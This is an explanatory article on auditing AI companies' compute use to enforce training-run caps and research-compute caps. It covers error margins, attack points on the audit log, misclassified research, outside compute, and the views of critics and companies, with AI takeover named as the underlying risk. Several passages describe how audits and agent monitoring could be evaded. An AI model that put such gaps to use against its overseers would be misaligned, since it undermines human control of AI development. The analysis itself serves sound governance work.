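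This sample would be good at picking up a large run disguised as safety research. In two weeks, the example fleet performs about 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including 1.9 × 10²⁴ in the "other research" row. A run at MIRI's cap would make up more than half of the compute in that row, so 30 random picks would almost certainly include it. The auditor would still have to recognise it as training, and the sample would miss a run misreported as customer service because it covers only research projects.

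At first, companies could put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires. Dean and Larsen want the disclosures moved as soon as possible to financial filings or some other channel where a false statement carries real liability. They think this would make chief executives and boards check their figures more carefully. It would not stop an executive who was prepared to lie, nor would it expose a conspiracy that the leadership didn't know about.

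### Why approving single runs takes a full account

Lifland argues that a government would need a full account of a company's computation even if it only wanted to approve large training runs. Auditors have to establish both that the computation they can see was used as the company says and that the company did no other computation. Without the second check, a company that is refused permission for a run can do it on chips that nobody is monitoring.

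Lifland extends this argument to nearly every proposal short of switching the chips off. A rule that requires developers to monitor their AI agents fails if the developers can turn off the monitoring on hidden chips. A rule against using the newest model for research requires auditors to check that no internal job is running it, and that the company isn't getting the same help through a product it sells to the public or from another company's model.

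The argument is sound for the inventory and the log, and treaty designers had reached the same conclusion through compute accounting. It gives less support to classification by purpose, the most contentious part of VCAD. An inspector enforcing a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per run has to know how large each run was, but not whether its aim was safety or profit. A treaty could adopt the log and leave out the judgement about capabilities, unless it also limited research.

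### Stored progress and the cap on research

Lifland also argues that if a regulator delays only training runs, a "software overhang" of unused improvements builds up, which is a reason to limit research as well. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a model's estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pre-training run would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days if research continued. That is about 6% of the delay. Lifland thinks the model underestimates the effect, but only slightly.

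The same post estimates the effect of waiting periods, during which a company is barred from using a new model to improve the next one. A 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions. The comparison with the pre-training delay is a little unfair, because the waiting period would apply throughout the transition to much more capable AI, while the pre-training delay would happen only once.

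Waiting periods slow research indirectly. Capping the share of a company's computation that goes to capabilities research is more direct, and it is the limit the AI Futures Project favours most. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would add a year before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI automates AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable arrangement, such as *Plan A* or MIRI's agreement.

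The estimate depends on how far AI research relies on computation rather than on ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

If a company cut its research computation from 66% of its fleet to 15% and its labour stayed the same, software progress would fall to about 51% of its former rate. The fall would probably be larger, because much of the labour now comes from AI agents, which also need computation. The evaluation group METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, but Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have increased its research computation to make use of the extra labour, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. If that is right, limiting research computation would have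 a substantial effect.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is more sceptical. Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computation needed to develop each. Among the innovations that used significant resources, the computation required doubled every year. Even so, Barnett doubts that caps on computation alone would slow innovation dramatically. The two findings are compatible if many useful ideas take little computation to test while the largest gains require increasing amounts, but nobody can be confident that a 15% cap would delay innovation by a full year.

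A research cap also leaves room for another kind of sudden progress if the cap ends. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if two countries pause software while they keep building data centres, the additional chips will make an intelligence explosion much faster if the deal collapses. The same applies on a smaller scale to a single company. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that dropped the limit could raise the share of its computation spent on capabilities from 20% back to 66%, more than tripling it without buying any chips.

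The AI Futures Project accepts that this danger grows the longer an agreement lasts. Its August 2026 post *How to pace the US frontier* gives this danger as the reason *Plan A* includes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which, as the name suggests, both sides would lose their chips if the deal collapsed. Delaying runs builds up unused software, while capping research leaves a growing stock of chips that could return to research, so negotiators have to choose which stockpile they fear more. MIRI's agreement limits both by restricting research techniques and keeping all large clusters under inspection.

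### What an error of 6% would leave uncovered

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would give companies a strong motive to cheat. Their diagram of the process marks seven points of attack, five in the logging and two in the later classification and weighting. They argue that additional auditing could hold the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure to cheat. They base that figure on reasoning about attacks and countermeasures, and it has not yet been tested in a trial audit at a company.

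A 6% error is large relative to a cap on individual training runs. The 100,000-chip cluster can perform about 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. If the 6% is a share of all its computation, the auditor could miss about 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for 75 runs at MIRI's cap. The error would have to fall to 0.08% to rule out a single missed run.

With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the missing computation would be three quarters of a run at the cap, so the audit would barely be enough. At around 133,000 chips, the missing computation would equal a full run. A company with a million H100-equivalents could fit seven such runs a year within the audit's error.

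The same error matters much less for a cap on research. Suppose a company reports exactly 15% and the true figure is 21%. It has far exceeded the limit, but it is still using less than a third of the 66% in the unrestricted example. By Greenblatt's formula, its software progress would run at about 60% of the old rate, instead of 51% at the limit. To be sure that a company was within the 15% limit, an auditor could accept a reported figure of at most 9%.

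VCAD therefore suits its intended purpose far better than it would suit a low training cap. An error of a few percentage points is acceptable when enforcing a limit on shares, but it could hide a run that exceeds the cap if the fleet is thousands of times larger than one run needs.

### Misclassified research and outside computation

Dean and Larsen worry most about two of the seven attacks, which they say can happen without explicit deception. A company can classify capabilities research as something else, or benefit from computation that other companies perform. They want every disclosure to state explicitly that the company does neither.

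Activities are hard to classify, even for honest people. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies reframe their projects to get around it. They reject the simplest option, counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work, because it would leave no room for safety research or for serving the public. But they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than let real capabilities work through. Their definition also leaves out activities that need little computation. If the boundary proves too hard to police, they suggest withdrawing the exceptions for narrow safety work, narrow product development or both.

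The AI Futures Project's August post proposed instead that companies devote at least 70% of their computation to outside customers and 25% to safety research, and publish the code and results of the safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used the safety share for capabilities research would pay for all of it while its competitors got the results for free, so auditors wouldn't need to decide whether a project was really about safety.

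Publication could also make the safety research less relevant to the systems that matter, because a company may not want to test its best models and methods in experiments that everyone can read about. The August post therefore suggests starting the minimum at about 5% and raising it only if the work turns out to produce more safety than capability.

Computation done outside the company is harder to account for. Another firm could generate training data and sell it to the company, and the chip-hours would not appear in the company's log. The August post proposes banning companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data. A treaty registry would partly solve the problem because it would also cover the other firm's clusters, if they were large enough to register and in a member state. Inspectors would still have to connect the two firms' records.

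### Critics and companies

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, says limits on inputs such as computation are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but "seem fairly easy to game". Leicht would eventually combine them with safety standards that developers must meet before continuing and with limits on the rate of progress itself. The Institute for Progress (IFP) would shift resources away from automated AI research only after that research had crossed a defined risk threshold. Such conditional limits would not restrict companies until there was evidence of danger, but auditors would need the accounts in place beforehand.

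An economic model raises doubts about taking any computation from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking computation for extra safety work from customers with taking it from capabilities research. In one version of the model, a full-speed race has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Taking computation from customers early on lowers this to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research. Which option sacrifices less depends on how much customers gain when the most capable models arrive. The result depends on assumed figures for how much safety research helps. Enforcing either policy would require an audited split of computation by use.

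Even supporters of a research cap think the choice is close. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a post under Lifland's and Dean's usernames, rates the cap as similar to or slightly better than a rule that researchers may use only older models. It recommends combining the two or pushing for whichever proves more feasible. The post responds to the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who prefers to block internal use of new models.

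Companies have so far responded mainly to the general idea of pacing. According to Lifland, Amodei has more faith in blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security than in capping research computation. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has suggested that the company might move more of its computation from research to inference, though Leicht notes that cynics could see this as an attempt to present Meta's weaker research record as a virtue. Without an audited log, outsiders would have no good way to tell how much computation had moved.

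Rival governments would also want more assurance than a company's auditor could give them. According to the August post, auditors with employee-like access would be sufficient for American regulation, and harsh penalties and protected whistleblowers might even be enough to verify the share of compute that goes to customers. For an agreement with China, the post recommends hardware checks such as network taps, and predicts that both governments would demand deeper access before believing each other's figures. The two governments would first have to agree on who the auditors were.
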